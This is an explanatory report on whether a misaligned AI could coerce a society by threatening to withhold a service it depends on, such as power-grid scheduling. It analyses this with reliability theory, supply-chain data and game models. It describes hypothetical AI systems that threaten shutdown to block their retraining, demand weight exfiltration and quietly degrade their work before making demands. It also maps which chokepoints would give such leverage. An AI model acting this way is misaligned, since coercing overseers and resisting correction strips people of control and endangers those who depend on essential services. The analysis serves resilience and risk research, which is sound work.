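# Whether coercion through AI service denial needs broad control or one indispensable chokepoint

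## The disagreement and its terms

Coercion through AI service denial is a scenario from research on catastrophic AI risk in which an AI system does work that a society depends on and threatens to stop unless people give it something it wants. The scenario assumes *misalignment*, meaning that the system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. It usually appears as one step in a longer account of AI systems taking power from humans, and writers who mention it disagree about how much of a country the system would have to run before the threat could work.

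Suppose a national grid operator hands the minute-by-minute scheduling of power stations to an AI system. One afternoon the system sends the operator's engineers a message saying it will stop scheduling at six o'clock unless the company that built it cancels a planned retraining and copies the model to a server abroad. The minister asks two advisers what to do. One tells her to refuse because other firms sell scheduling software, retired engineers remember how to do the job by telephone, and a supplier the country can replace has no leverage. The other tells her that nobody can get a replacement working by six, and that hospitals and water pumps will begin to fail soon afterwards. The two advisers represent the two sides of the disagreement.

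### Terms

A *function* is a job that society needs done, such as keeping the power grid in balance, whoever does it. A *provider* is an organisation or AI system able to perform a function. In the minister's case, the AI system, the rival software firms and the retired engineers are all providers. The *controller* is the AI system, or the set of AI systems acting on one aim, that could withhold services. If ten providers all run copies of one model and the copies act on one aim, there is only one controller, even though the market may look healthy.

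*Service denial* means withholding or degrading a function that others rely on. *Coercion* means getting someone to act against their wishes by threatening a harm that the threatener will lift if they comply. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of coercion in 1969, and *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on the ethics of AI assistance, adapts it to cases where one party depends on another. In one of its examples, an older adult accepts unwanted surveillance because refusing would mean losing resources they rely on. In another, a firm that controls an online gateway to ordinary social life extracts personal data from users by threatening to lock them out. Withholding a service can therefore coerce people just as force can. But the threatener must be willing to lift the harm in return for compliance, because a target who will lose the service either way has no reason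 to give in.

Whether a threat of this kind is serious depends on two lengths of time. *Time to harm* (H) is how long society can go without a function before the damage is severe. *Time to substitute* (S) is how long it takes to restore the function by other means. A provider is *substitutable* if S is shorter than H, so that others can take over its work before serious harm is done. If hospital generators last a day and the engineers need eight hours to restore manual scheduling, the minister faces an expensive nuisance. If those times were reversed, she would face an emergency. A *fallback*, a backup method kept ready in case the usual one fails, shortens S.

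An *indispensable function* is one that no other function can replace and whose loss causes severe harm. A *chokepoint* is an indispensable function that one controller can withhold completely, which is a considerably stricter requirement.

### The two arguments

Nobody appears to have set out either argument in full. The versions below are reconstructions from remarks that people made while arguing about something larger. The broad-control argument runs:

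1. A threat to withhold a service moves people only if refusal would really cost them the service.
2. People who lose a service from one provider turn to another provider.
3. If they complete the switch before serious harm sets in, the threat fails.
4. They can complete it in time as long as most providers remain outside the controller's hands.
5. Therefore a controller that wants to coerce people must hold most of the providers they could switch to.

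The chokepoint argument runs:

1. Some functions have no substitute. If grid balancing stops, nothing else does its job.
2. A society cannot tolerate the loss of such a function beyond a short time to harm.
3. One controller holds, or will hold, at least one such function completely, and restoring it by other means would take longer than the time to harm.
4. People who face an intolerable loss, and who can avert it only by complying, will comply.
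5. Therefore control of one function is enough.

The two conclusions can both be true. If the broad-control argument is applied one function at a time, and a function has only one provider, then controlling most of its providers means controlling that one, and the two arguments agree. A defender of broad control can also accept the logic of the chokepoint argument but deny that any function fits its description. The two sides disagree mostly about a factual claim in the chokepoint argument, that one controller can withhold a whole function for longer than society can wait. Showing that a function has no substitute does not establish this claim, because the function may still have many providers. A town has no substitute for water, for example, but it may have three wells.

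The broad-control argument also has a weakness, which is its assumption that coercion requires control of most capacity. Suppose a controller holds a share *c* of the capacity in use, and every other provider can raise its output by a fraction *s*. If the controller withdraws service, the others can meet the whole demand only if (1 − *c*)(1 + *s*) is at least 1, so the controller can cause a shortfall once its share exceeds *s*/(1 + *s*). With a quarter of spare capacity, that threshold is one fifth of the market. The controller needs a majority only where its rivals could at least double their output. Software firms might manage that by running more copies if they can get enough computers, but power stations could not. Because rationing can soften a shortfall, exceeding the threshold may not be enough to make customers give in.

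The argument also assumes that the remaining providers would keep working. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) cautions that combining different models in a system protects it only so far as the models fail independently. A shared hidden vulnerability, a common tool interface, or one attacker with influence over several components can undo that protection. When several providers go down together through something they share, engineers call it *common-cause failure*. Diversity still helps, since more things must go wrong before harm gets through, but counting companies overstates how much it helps.

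The weakest part of the chokepoint argument is its claim that people will comply. Large losses do not always produce surrender, and a government may accept a week of disruption to avoid setting a precedent. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the claim that an AI system is safe, describes the published scenario closest to the minister's predicament. AI systems that have become integral to hospitals, electric grids or food supply "go on strike" and privately threaten to bring infrastructure down unless developers help them *exfiltrate their weights* (copy out the numerical parameters that make up the model). The developers then risk catastrophe whether or not they give in, so it is no longer obvious that a rational target would comply.

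The paper classes this strike among strategies that need many AI subsystems to participate, which puts it only partly on the broad-control side. Many copies would have to act together, but they could all work within one function, such as running a power grid.

### Who has argued what

The idea that a variety of AI systems protects people is older than the debate about withheld services, and its advocates usually have domination or war in mind. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022, Holden Karnofsky considered the objection that if many companies and governments have AI, a balance of power will stop any one actor from bringing civilisation down. He thought this was a reasonable reply to many horror stories, but not to one in which AI systems coordinate against humans, because what matters then is the total number and resources of AI systems compared with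 those of people. He estimated that the developer of the first human-level system could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

The objection still has supporters. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, records it as the argument that defensive AI systems will be at least as smart as any attacker, so advanced systems will keep one another from dominating humanity. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) goes further, treating misalignment as inevitable and proposing competition among partly aligned systems as the remedy.

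A more concrete exchange followed AI 2027, a scenario in which misaligned AI kills nearly everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised it and warned against relying on one aligned AI hegemon. He reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) shared the worry about a hegemon but expected power to have consolidated too far by then, and held that a six-month lead would probably be enough for the strongest system to win. Kokotajlo would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had an aligned system. Tom Davidson objected in the comments that physical infrastructure takes years to roll out, so six months would hardly matter. Abram Demski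 doubted that having more companies would help at all, since even thousands would train on similar data with similar methods. Davidson's point concerns how long substitution takes and Demski's concerns failures with a common cause, though neither was discussing a threat to withhold a service.

Bayesian Investor's *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line* (2026) compares AI systems with the OpenAI employees who swayed their company's management in November 2023, and concludes that AI workers would find leverage harder to come by. The company can restore the system from a backup, and the strikers would then have to recruit the restored copies or rely on human allies. The blogger also thought that current instances coordinate too poorly to organise a strike. That second point reflects the models of June 2026 and may not last. The point about backups is stronger, because a backup cuts the time needed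 to replace the striker to almost zero. However, the replacement works only if the restored copy does not share the striker's aim, and a copy of a misaligned model may well share it.

On the other side, the chokepoint idea came up almost by accident, in a question from an audience. *What failure looks like* (Christiano 2019), a widely read post, describes a *correlated automation failure*, in which a war or cyberattack disrupts a few automated systems, the disturbance pushes others outside the conditions of their training, and they fail in turn. Christiano found it hard to see how unaided people could withstand this without a large, expensive effort to depend less on machines. Four years later, in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano 2023), he again pictured many systems failing at once. Someone in the audience asked whether humanity was already in that position,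 since a power grid failure would kill a large fraction of it. Christiano found that plausible, but said he had in mind a particular class of AI systems turning on people. He thought that if every system trained by deep learning had done so that day, people would probably have been all right.

The questioner and Christiano both had a point, since a grid failure can be lethal even if no AI system is in a position to cause one. But Christiano gave his reassurance in early 2023, when AI systems were in charge of much less than they are now.

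Other work identifies the functions at stake but does not analyse the threat to withhold them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on international law, lists power grids, communication networks and the global financial system as places where the consequences of shutting down an embedded AI could be too severe to contemplate. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith's report on AI takeover, adds that automated infrastructure should be easier for a misaligned system to control than infrastructure that needs human labour. By that reasoning, keeping staff in a control room is an expense that also provides a fallback.

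*Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series that presents individual authors' views, gives the fullest account of how the dependence would build up. It argues that powerful AI systems will not need to seize the grid, the financial system or the internet, because people will hand them over. Whichever model performs best goes straight into whatever makes money or saves lives, and firms that stop to check its decisions lose to firms that don't. A hospital that saves two hundred lives a week with AI, up from one hundred without it, cannot drop the AI without seeming to kill a hundred patients. So unplugging does more harm with each generation of AI. The essay illustrates how people react to proposals to switch things off with an example from 1931, when the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes to honor Thomas Edison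 after his death. After an outcry, it settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

This supports the chokepoint side less directly than it seems to. An AI system that is too harmful to unplug is protected from its users without threatening anybody, but that protection is different from the ability to extract a concession. The hospital example also measures loss against a new and better normal. A hospital that falls back to saving one hundred lives has suffered a grave loss but still works, and even a poor substitute may be enough to resist a threat.

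The essay also includes a point for the other side, which is that AI makes it easier to switch providers because it can convert old data and rebuild software that once tied a customer to one supplier. The essayist grants that the market might stay divided among providers, but replies that every major lab intends to build the single best model. It is a forecast that customers would then all converge on that model. Easy switching works against such convergence in an emergency, even if it speeds it in ordinary times.

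*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and co-authors, describes a slower kind of dependence. In their account, AI displaces people from the economy, then from culture and the running of the state, without any system having to issue a demand. Losses in each area weaken people's ability to resist in the others. States that no longer need their citizens' labour lose a reason to serve them, and officials rely on AI systems to draft and even interpret the law. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, includes the reply that people would still own the capital and could tax AI systems' earnings. The notes also argue that the most convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few humans, rather than disempowering everyone.

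The notes end, however, with a scenario in which Kulveit and his colleagues could still be right. There are about twenty frontier AI companies, several geopolitical blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting the models, and competition drives people to deploy systems that serve them badly. A minister in that world could always find another supplier, which would protect her from a threat to cut off service but do little to prevent the slow loss of human influence.

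### Harm, concession and lasting control

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing three outcomes. An AI system might cause harm, win a concession, or gain lasting control, and each is harder to achieve than the one before.

AI failures can cause harm without a demand or a hostile aim. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives blackouts and hospital shutdowns as possible results of unanticipated failures in AI that runs critical infrastructure. Such an outage can be evidence of how much damage the loss of a function does, but not of whether anyone would have given in to a demand to prevent it.

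To win a concession, a controller has to make its demand known to someone with the authority to grant it. That person must believe that refusing will bring the harm and complying will avoid it, and must consider the concession less bad than the harm. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes *power-to*, the capacity to achieve things, from *power-over*, the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. One party can gain power-to without anyone else losing any, as when a researcher grows rich by curing a disease. Service denial converts power-to into power-over, so a controller that can run a grid can use that ability to direct a minister.

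Bales also doubts that force would always benefit an AI system, and thinks trade could serve it better. People would retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and if there were several AI powers, people might ally with some against others. His case for human disempowerment through power-over works best in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where AI systems are strong enough to overpower people but still need their labour or fear their resistance. A controller that makes demands must be near that zone, since it wants something from people that it cannot simply take. Withholding a service falls between force and trade. Bales allows that AI systems might exert power through economic levers alone, though he thinks this complicates the argument.

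Lasting control is the most demanding outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing its meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it. They note that delegating work to AI is not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to change the arrangement. Bales likewise concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, and he considers the existing arguments for expecting it speculative.

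A chokepoint alone gives a controller less than this because its leverage is temporary. Once the minister receives a threat, she will start building a substitute, and if that takes six months, the controller has about six months of leverage. To keep it longer, the controller would have to block each new provider as it appeared, which requires broad control. Alternatively, the controller can use the first threat to demand a concession that lasts. In *Safety Cases*, the striking AI systems want help exfiltrating their weights. If they get it, the operator can later put its engineers back in the control room and retire the AI system, but the copy abroad will keep running, though it will need something else to withhold.

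## What must be controlled: functions, providers and substitutes

To have even six months of leverage, a controller must be able to stop something. How much it must control to do that depends less on the number of providers than on how they are arranged. Reliability theory, the branch of engineering that determines which failures of parts make a whole system fail, can describe this arrangement compactly.

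A part's state is 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Engineers call a system *parallel* if it works as long as any one of its parts works, like a house with several water taps. The state of a parallel system is the maximum of its parts' states, as the mathematics paper *Constructive covers of a finite set* (2020) sets out. A *series* system works only if every part works, like a chain, so its state is the minimum.

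Society's dependence on services combines the two. People need every indispensable function, and for each function they need at least one provider that can do the job. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be the state of provider *i* of function *j*. Then the state of the whole is

φ = minⱼ (maxᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ)

Engineers call φ the *structure function*. The broad-control argument concerns the maximum inside the brackets: while one adequate provider survives, customers can go there. The chokepoint argument concerns the minimum outside them, because a single function at 0 brings φ to 0 however well the others are running. (A φ of 0 means that people lack something they cannot do without. It does not mean that every service has gone dark.)

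### Cut sets

A *cut set* is a group of parts whose joint loss stops the system even if everything else works. Marichal (2014), in *Structure functions and minimal path sets*, defines a cut set as *minimal* when no smaller group inside it would do the same. IEEE's reference page *Fault Tree Analysis* calls a minimal cut set with one member a single point of failure. If each provider serves only one function, and any one provider can carry that function alone, the minimal cut sets are each function's complete list of providers. Those lists should include any people who can do the job. *Minimal Cut Set Approach*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), defines the term to cover combinations of component and human failures. If retired engineers can run a grid by telephone, someone who controls all the scheduling software still lacks one member of the cut set.

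Suppose three indispensable functions have five, four and three equal providers, twelve in all. A controller that holds four of the five, three of the four and two of the three has nine providers, three quarters of the total, but cannot stop any of the functions. It could stop the whole system by holding only the three providers of the third function. If the system also had a fourth indispensable function with a single provider, controlling that one provider out of thirteen would be enough.

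The two sides are measuring different quantities. In the three-function system, a holding of as many as nine can leave every function running, while a holding of as few as three can stop one. Someone who looks at the first number will conclude that a controller needs almost everything, and someone who looks at the second that it needs a quarter.

Between them, the outcome depends on how the controller acquired its providers. Marichal describes a system's *signature*, a list of the probabilities that the first, second, third and later failures will be the one that stops the system when parts fail in random order. For the twelve providers, the signature gives a 1 in 220 chance that the first three acquired at random form a complete cut set. By the ninth random acquisition, the chance of holding a complete cut set is about 73%, and on average the controller needs between eight and nine providers.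 An AI system that spread through the economy without a plan would therefore fit the broad-control account fairly well, at least in this example, whereas one that chose its positions would not. Game models examine how a defender should respond to that choice. With the fourth function added, the average under random acquisition falls to just under six of thirteen.

Counting by share can mislead even in a small system whose providers are all the same size. Marichal describes a four-part system that runs if parts 1 and 2 work, or 2 and 3, or 3 and 4. Each pair of parts is half of the system, but only three of the six pairs stop it when lost: 1 and 3, 2 and 3, and 2 and 4. Losing 1 and 2, for example, leaves 3 and 4 to keep it running. In this system one provider can take part in several ways of getting the work done, which the minimum-and-maximum formula cannot handle as it stands. For such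 systems one lists the minimal cut sets directly and checks whether the controller holds every part of at least one.

### When survivors cannot carry the load

The example so far assumed that a single surviving provider could serve everybody, which is false of most physical services. Let a function have *n* providers, each with one unit of capacity, running at *utilisation* *u* (the fraction of capacity in use). Let *e* be the share of the load that is essential, meaning the part that people cannot postpone or ration away. The essential load is then *nue*. After the loss of *m* providers the survivors can supply *n* − *m*, so the function survives if

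*m* ≤ *n*(1 − *ue*)

If five providers run at 80% utilisation and all of the load is essential, the right-hand side is 1. When one provider is lost, the other four can just carry the load by running at full capacity. When two are lost, the remaining three face four providers' worth of essential work, and the function fails.

At the same utilisation, the three-function system behaves very differently from the one that withstood nine losses. The table shows how many losses stop each function.

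| | One survivor is enough | All load essential | Half the load essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function with 5 providers | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Function with 4 providers | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Function with 3 providers | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Largest holding that stops nothing | 9 | 1 | 6 |

When all of the load is essential, any provider in the two smaller functions is a single point of failure. Seven of the twelve providers could each interrupt an essential service alone, even though none has a monopoly. Those who argue that one chokepoint is enough usually cite a provider's uniqueness, but they could also cite tight capacity.

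Dividing the formula by *n* gives a threshold share, 1 − *ue*, that does not depend on the number of providers. If all of the load is essential, this is the threshold already worked out from spare capacity, one fifth of the market at 80% utilisation. The essential share accounts for rationing. If a government can cut demand to the essential half, the threshold at the same utilisation rises from 20% to 60% of capacity. A controller needs a majority only where *ue* is below one half, so the broad-control side is right about countries that can ration well or that keep their providers lightly loaded.

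Spare capacity protects each customer less than it seems to when many customers count on it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, lists as a mitigating factor that most application developers keep a live backup with a second provider. Each backup may work on its own, but if two of five equal-sized providers at 80% utilisation stop together, they displace work equal to 1.6 providers' full capacity, and the other three have room for only 0.6. In *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) point out that manufacturers face the same problem, because a supplier that has failed one customer may have failed several, which then all turn to the same backups.

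### Time to harm and time to substitute

A complete cut set gives leverage only if time to substitute (*S*) exceeds time to harm (*H*). Let *R*(*t*) be the capacity available from other sources, including manual work, *t* days after the controller withdraws service. Time to substitute is the first day on which *R*(*t*) reaches the essential load. In the five-provider case, a controller that withdraws two providers leaves three units of capacity against a need of four. If the remaining providers can add a quarter of a unit a day, they close the gap on the fourth day. The threat therefore gives no leverage over a society that can hold out for a week. A society that suffers severe damage from the second day would face two days of it if it refused the demand.

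Simchi-Levi and colleagues developed a version of this comparison for the Ford Motor Company, which bought from 1,400 direct suppliers at 4,400 sites. Their *time-to-survive* is the longest the system can run without losing performance after one node drops out, and their *time-to-recover* is how long that node takes to return to full function. Both differ slightly from the quantities needed here, because a factory loses performance well before a society suffers severe harm, and recovery of the original supplier is only one route to a substitute. Their approach is still useful here. The researchers distrusted recovery times because suppliers tend to be optimistic about their own recovery, so they computed survival times first and closely questioned only the suppliers whose loss Ford could not survive for long. For many of these suppliers, the survival time was less than a week.

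They then simulated the loss of each site for its full recovery time, assuming that Ford would shift stock, redirect supplies and idle plants in the best possible way. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 (61%) caused no loss of vehicle production, and 408 (9%) caused a very high one. This is the pattern to expect if harm depends on which functions lack substitutes, and it counts against judging dependence by totals. The assumption of an optimal response probably makes Ford look more resilient than it is. Because the data come from car parts, they are evidence about the structure of dependence but weak evidence of how many AI providers would prove critical.

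MIT News, reporting on Simchi-Levi's work, described no correlation between what a manufacturer spends with a supplier and the profit it would lose if the supplies stopped. Ford's worst exposures were to makers of relatively cheap components. A manufacturer can stockpile such components, which lengthens time to harm. A grid operator cannot stockpile next Tuesday's schedule, but it can keep the software, computers and trained staff needed to produce one, which shortens time to substitute.

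*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) sorts the AI dependencies of financial firms into three classes. A dependency is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or provider in acceptable time, *degradable* if the service could fall back on a manual process or a fixed set of rules, and *irreducible* if it has no viable fallback. The measure for degradable dependencies is the *impact tolerance*, the longest or most severe disruption to a service that a regulated firm has decided it can bear. This is a regulatory concept similar to time to harm. This report uses "substitutable" more broadly, to cover both of the first two classes.

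Shelby's strongest point is that firms can misclassify their own dependencies. If a fallback exists on paper but has no staff, or its staff have forgotten how to do the work, he calls it "fictional", and the dependency is irreducible even if the firm's register says otherwise. In one of his invented cases, a bank replaces a rules engine for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model and then scraps the engine. In another, a customer-service assistant is backed by a staffed call centre, which is a safe arrangement until the firm closes the call centre to save money. Removing a fallback lengthens *S* without changing the number of providers, so a cut set that gave a controller no leverage last year may give it some this year.

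Partial withdrawal can go unnoticed. Shelby stresses that a model can keep answering promptly and in the right format while its answers get worse, and that monitoring built to catch outages will show the service as healthy. A controller that quietly degraded its work before making a demand could use up part of the time to harm before anyone began looking for a substitute. If the threat is open and has a deadline, operators can start looking at once.

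### Common causes

Cut sets show which losses would stop the system. How likely those losses are to happen together is another matter, and here the number of providers can be badly misleading. Suppose that each provider in the original three-function system is compromised with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and that one survivor is again enough. The function with five providers fails with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. The one with four fails 0.8% of the time, and the one with three 2.7%. Since the system needs all of them, it fails with probability

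1 − (1 − 0.3⁵)(1 − 0.3⁴)(1 − 0.3³) ≈ 3.7%

Adding the fourth function, which has only one provider, raises the probability of failure to about 32.6%. These figures assume that providers are compromised independently. If they instead all run models descended from the same base model, and a shared flaw decides whether all of them are compromised, the three-function system fails 30% of the time, eight times as often as before, even though no function depends on a single provider. The four-function system's probability of failure falls slightly, from 32.6% to 30%. Diversity among the other twelve providers therefore gives almost no protection when the fourth function has only one provider.

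Real cases fall between fully independent and fully shared failures. If a shared flaw accounts for a tenth of each provider's 0.3 probability of failure and independent flaws account for the rest, the three-function system fails about 5.8% of the time. If the shared flaw accounts for half, the system fails about 15.6% of the time.

Redundant components can all fail from a single shared cause. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the example of check valves that were installed backwards and not tested afterwards. It also considers three redundant components that each fail once in a thousand times. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion times. If just 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, they fail together once in 100,000 times, which is ten thousand times worse. Adding a fourth identical component would make the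 independent failure of every component a thousand times less likely, but it would not reduce failures from the shared cause. Common causes therefore matter more as identical parts are added, and a government worried about losing AI service gains very little by licensing two more resellers of the same model.

How far this applies to AI depends on how similar the models are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a few models underpin applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one can spread to everything built on it. It adds that models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. However, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that a single provider often maintains several model families that fail differently. Experiments have measured how similar models are, and their results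 belong with the other laboratory evidence.

Compromised providers are not necessarily under common control. If three providers go wrong separately and pursue different aims, they form a cut set, but nobody can promise to restore the function in return for a concession. The 3.7% therefore overstates the danger of coercion from independent failures. A common lineage is a greater concern for coercion than for reliability, because copies of one model are the most likely to share an aim as well as a flaw. But a shared flaw does not guarantee a shared aim, and if a fault crashes every copy at once, nobody is able to bargain.

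### Failure that spreads

Several functions can also fail one after another because one depends on another. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this propagation from common-mode failure and caution that correlated failures alone do not show that one service brought down the next. Using dissimilar providers helps against a common cause, while spreading failure calls for buffers, such as batteries at a telephone exchange, and functions that can run for a while when those they depend on are down.

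Mutual dependence makes spreading failure especially hard to reverse. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* argues that infrastructures depend on one another both physically and through information systems. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) describes how failure spread in Italy's blackout of 28 September 2003. Power stations supplied electricity to the servers of a communication network, and those servers controlled the distribution of power. When one station failed, servers lost power, which shut down more stations, and the failure passed back and forth until it had spread over more than half of the system.

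In the structure function as written, φ is already 0 once any indispensable function fails, so a failure that spreads to other functions does not change whether society is in trouble. Spreading does increase the harm, because people lose several functions instead of one. It can also shorten the time to harm, as when a town that could manage for days without power has water pumps that need it. And it can lengthen the time to substitute, because engineers may need telephones to restart the grid while the telephones need the grid. NASA's handbook handles feedback between two systems by cutting the loop, so that the analyst counts only each system's internal failures. This is sound practice for finding what can start a failure, but it leaves out the difficulty of restarting two systems that each need the other.

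The spread of disruption also brings in functions that nobody would have listed as critical. A messaging service may seem dispensable until it turns out that grid operators use it to confirm their instructions. Its providers, taken together, are then a cut set for the grid.

A threat to start a cascade is more frightening than a threat to stop one service. But a controller that cannot halt a cascade once it has begun can promise to spare people the harm only while the function is still running. Once the function stops, giving in may no longer help the victims.

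### Suppliers upstream

NASA's handbook describes two pumps that draw on one tank. Either pump would be enough to deliver water. Counting only the pumps gives a minimal cut set of two, but the shared tank is a cut set of one.

The structure function can represent this by multiplying each provider's state by the states of the suppliers that provider needs. A supplier that every provider of some function needs is then a cut set by itself. In the three-function example, suppose the three providers of the smallest function are separate companies with separate models, but all rent computers from the same cloud firm. That firm is a single point of failure outside the list of twelve. If two of the providers rent from one cloud firm and the third from another, the two cloud firms together form a cut set, as do the first cloud firm and the third provider.

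Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured supplier concentration at each layer behind AI services with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, on which 10,000 means a single supplier. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Use of frontier models scored about 1,150 and cloud infrastructure 1,410, both below that threshold. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms make, scored 4,174. Advanced chip packaging, about 90% of it done by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, scored 8,100. The machines that print the most advanced chips scored 10,000 because only the Dutch firm ASML makes them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, reports the same pattern of concentration at stages that cannot substitute for one another, and warns that overall market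 shares can understate dependence on particular inputs.

Akimitsu's low score for models comes from a single platform that routes requests among models, where no provider had a fifth of the usage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a combined 80% of the market. The two sources presumably count different customers' usage, and a business assessing its own exposure would want to know which figure describes its sector. A more serious problem is that the index can miss a chokepoint. The thirteen equal providers in the four-function example score 769 if treated as one market, which suggests strong competition, yet one of them can still stop the system. Such an index is informative only when the analyst draws the market around a single function, as Akimitsu tried to do for each layer.

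Akimitsu's economic argument also explains why dangerous inputs can be cheap. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the cost by about θ%. The metal gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a steep price rise hardly matters, but without any gallium nobody can make the chip at any price. Ford's cheap components pose the same kind of threat, which comes almost entirely from losing the supply.

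However, the time condition means that not all of these upstream monopolies are chokepoints for the minister. If ASML stopped shipping tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would go on working. The harm would build up over years as demand grew and equipment wore out, though building a rival to ASML might take even longer. A cloud firm that cut off its customers would stop their services the same day. The cloud layer is therefore more worrying for sudden service denial than ASML's near-monopoly, although it is only moderately concentrated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three cloud firms supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking on which AI agents run. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, accepts that open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and cheaper computation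 make the market easier to enter, but argues that they do not remove dependence on advanced chips and very large clouds. Still, a cloud firm cannot switch off a model that a hospital has downloaded and runs on its own computers, and that may be all the hospital needs to resist a threat.

Finding shared suppliers is harder than analysing them. Ford had up to ten tiers of suppliers, and its managers knew much less about the lower tiers, partly because suppliers were reluctant to name their own suppliers. The managers estimated that a conventional risk analysis of the direct suppliers alone would take two or three years and be out of date when it was finished. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit one second-tier supplier, and Ford had to idle worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines. Shelby makes a similar point about AI. A firm can see that its own call centre, office tools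 and document checks depend on one model provider, but it cannot see how many other firms in the sector depend on the same provider. Only somebody who can see the whole sector, in practice a regulator, could draw up the cut sets.

The owner of an upstream monopoly is also distinct from an AI system that might exploit it. People run TSMC and ASML, under government scrutiny. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that no firm in the chain is self-sufficient, since chip designers need foundries, foundries need foreign equipment, and equipment makers need specialised parts from abroad. One of these positions would become a chokepoint in the sense used here only if an AI system could withhold the output, for example by running the software that allocates a cloud firm's machines, and the firm's engineers could not regain control of that software in time.

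## Game models of attack and defence

A minister can use a list of minimal cut sets to identify which groups of providers she must not lose together, but not to predict how hard people will work to protect those providers or where a controller with limited means would strike. Economists study both questions with game models, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each landowner builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. A rising sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone, so the whole island's safety depends on its least protected stretch. Hirshleifer called this the *weakest-link* rule. Under the opposite rule, *best-shot*, safety depends on the best protected part. For example, if an enemy must get over several rings of walls to reach a city, the city's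 safety depends on the highest wall.

In a society that depends on services, protection follows the best-shot rule among the providers of one function and the weakest-link rule across functions. This has the same form as the structure function, with protective effort in place of working and failed states. *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) treats networks in the same way. The defender saves a minimal cut set by holding any one of its members, but must save every minimal cut set to keep the network connected.

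### Who pays for the fallback

Even with no attacker about, people may fail to keep fallbacks. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives each user of a shared system the payoff

P(F)*v* − *cx*

Here *x* is the user's own effort, *c* is the cost of a unit of effort, and *v* is the value of a working system to that user. F combines all users' efforts, and P(F) is the probability that the system works, which rises with F at a decreasing rate. Varian compares three ways of combining efforts: their sum, their minimum and their maximum.

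Suppose two hospitals depend on one grid, and each can help pay for a standby crew that can schedule power stations by hand. Let P(F), the chance that the grid works with F units of effort, be 1 − e^(−F). Each unit costs 1, and a working grid is worth 4 to the smaller hospital and 10 to the larger. On its own, the smaller hospital would buy 1.39 units, which gives a 75% chance that the grid works. The larger would buy 2.30 units, for a 90% chance. Further effort would cost each hospital more than it is worth to them.

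| How efforts combine | Who pays | Chance the grid works | Chance if the two acted as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Larger hospital only | 90% | 93% |
| Minimum | Both, at the smaller one's level | 75% | 86% |
| Maximum | Larger only, or smaller only | 90% or 75% | 93% |

Under the sum rule, the smaller hospital spends nothing because more protection is already in place than it would have bought. Varian shows more generally that the user with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the rest free ride. Under the minimum rule, the larger hospital gains nothing by exceeding the smaller one's effort, so the user with the lowest ratio sets the level. Any lower level, including no effort at all, would also be stable if both hospitals stuck to it, since neither could do better by changing its effort alone. Varian expects the two to settle on the highest stable level because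 both prefer it. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his earlier paper, predicts the same outcome.

Varian treats the maximum rule as equivalent to the sum, but the two can lead to different outcomes. If the smaller hospital has already hired a crew, the larger one will add to it under the sum rule, but under the maximum rule it would have to hire a better crew of its own. That would cost 2.30 and raise the chance from 75% to 90%, an improvement worth only 1.5 to the larger hospital, so it relies on the existing crew. The maximum rule therefore has two stable outcomes, and each hospital prefers the one in which the other pays.

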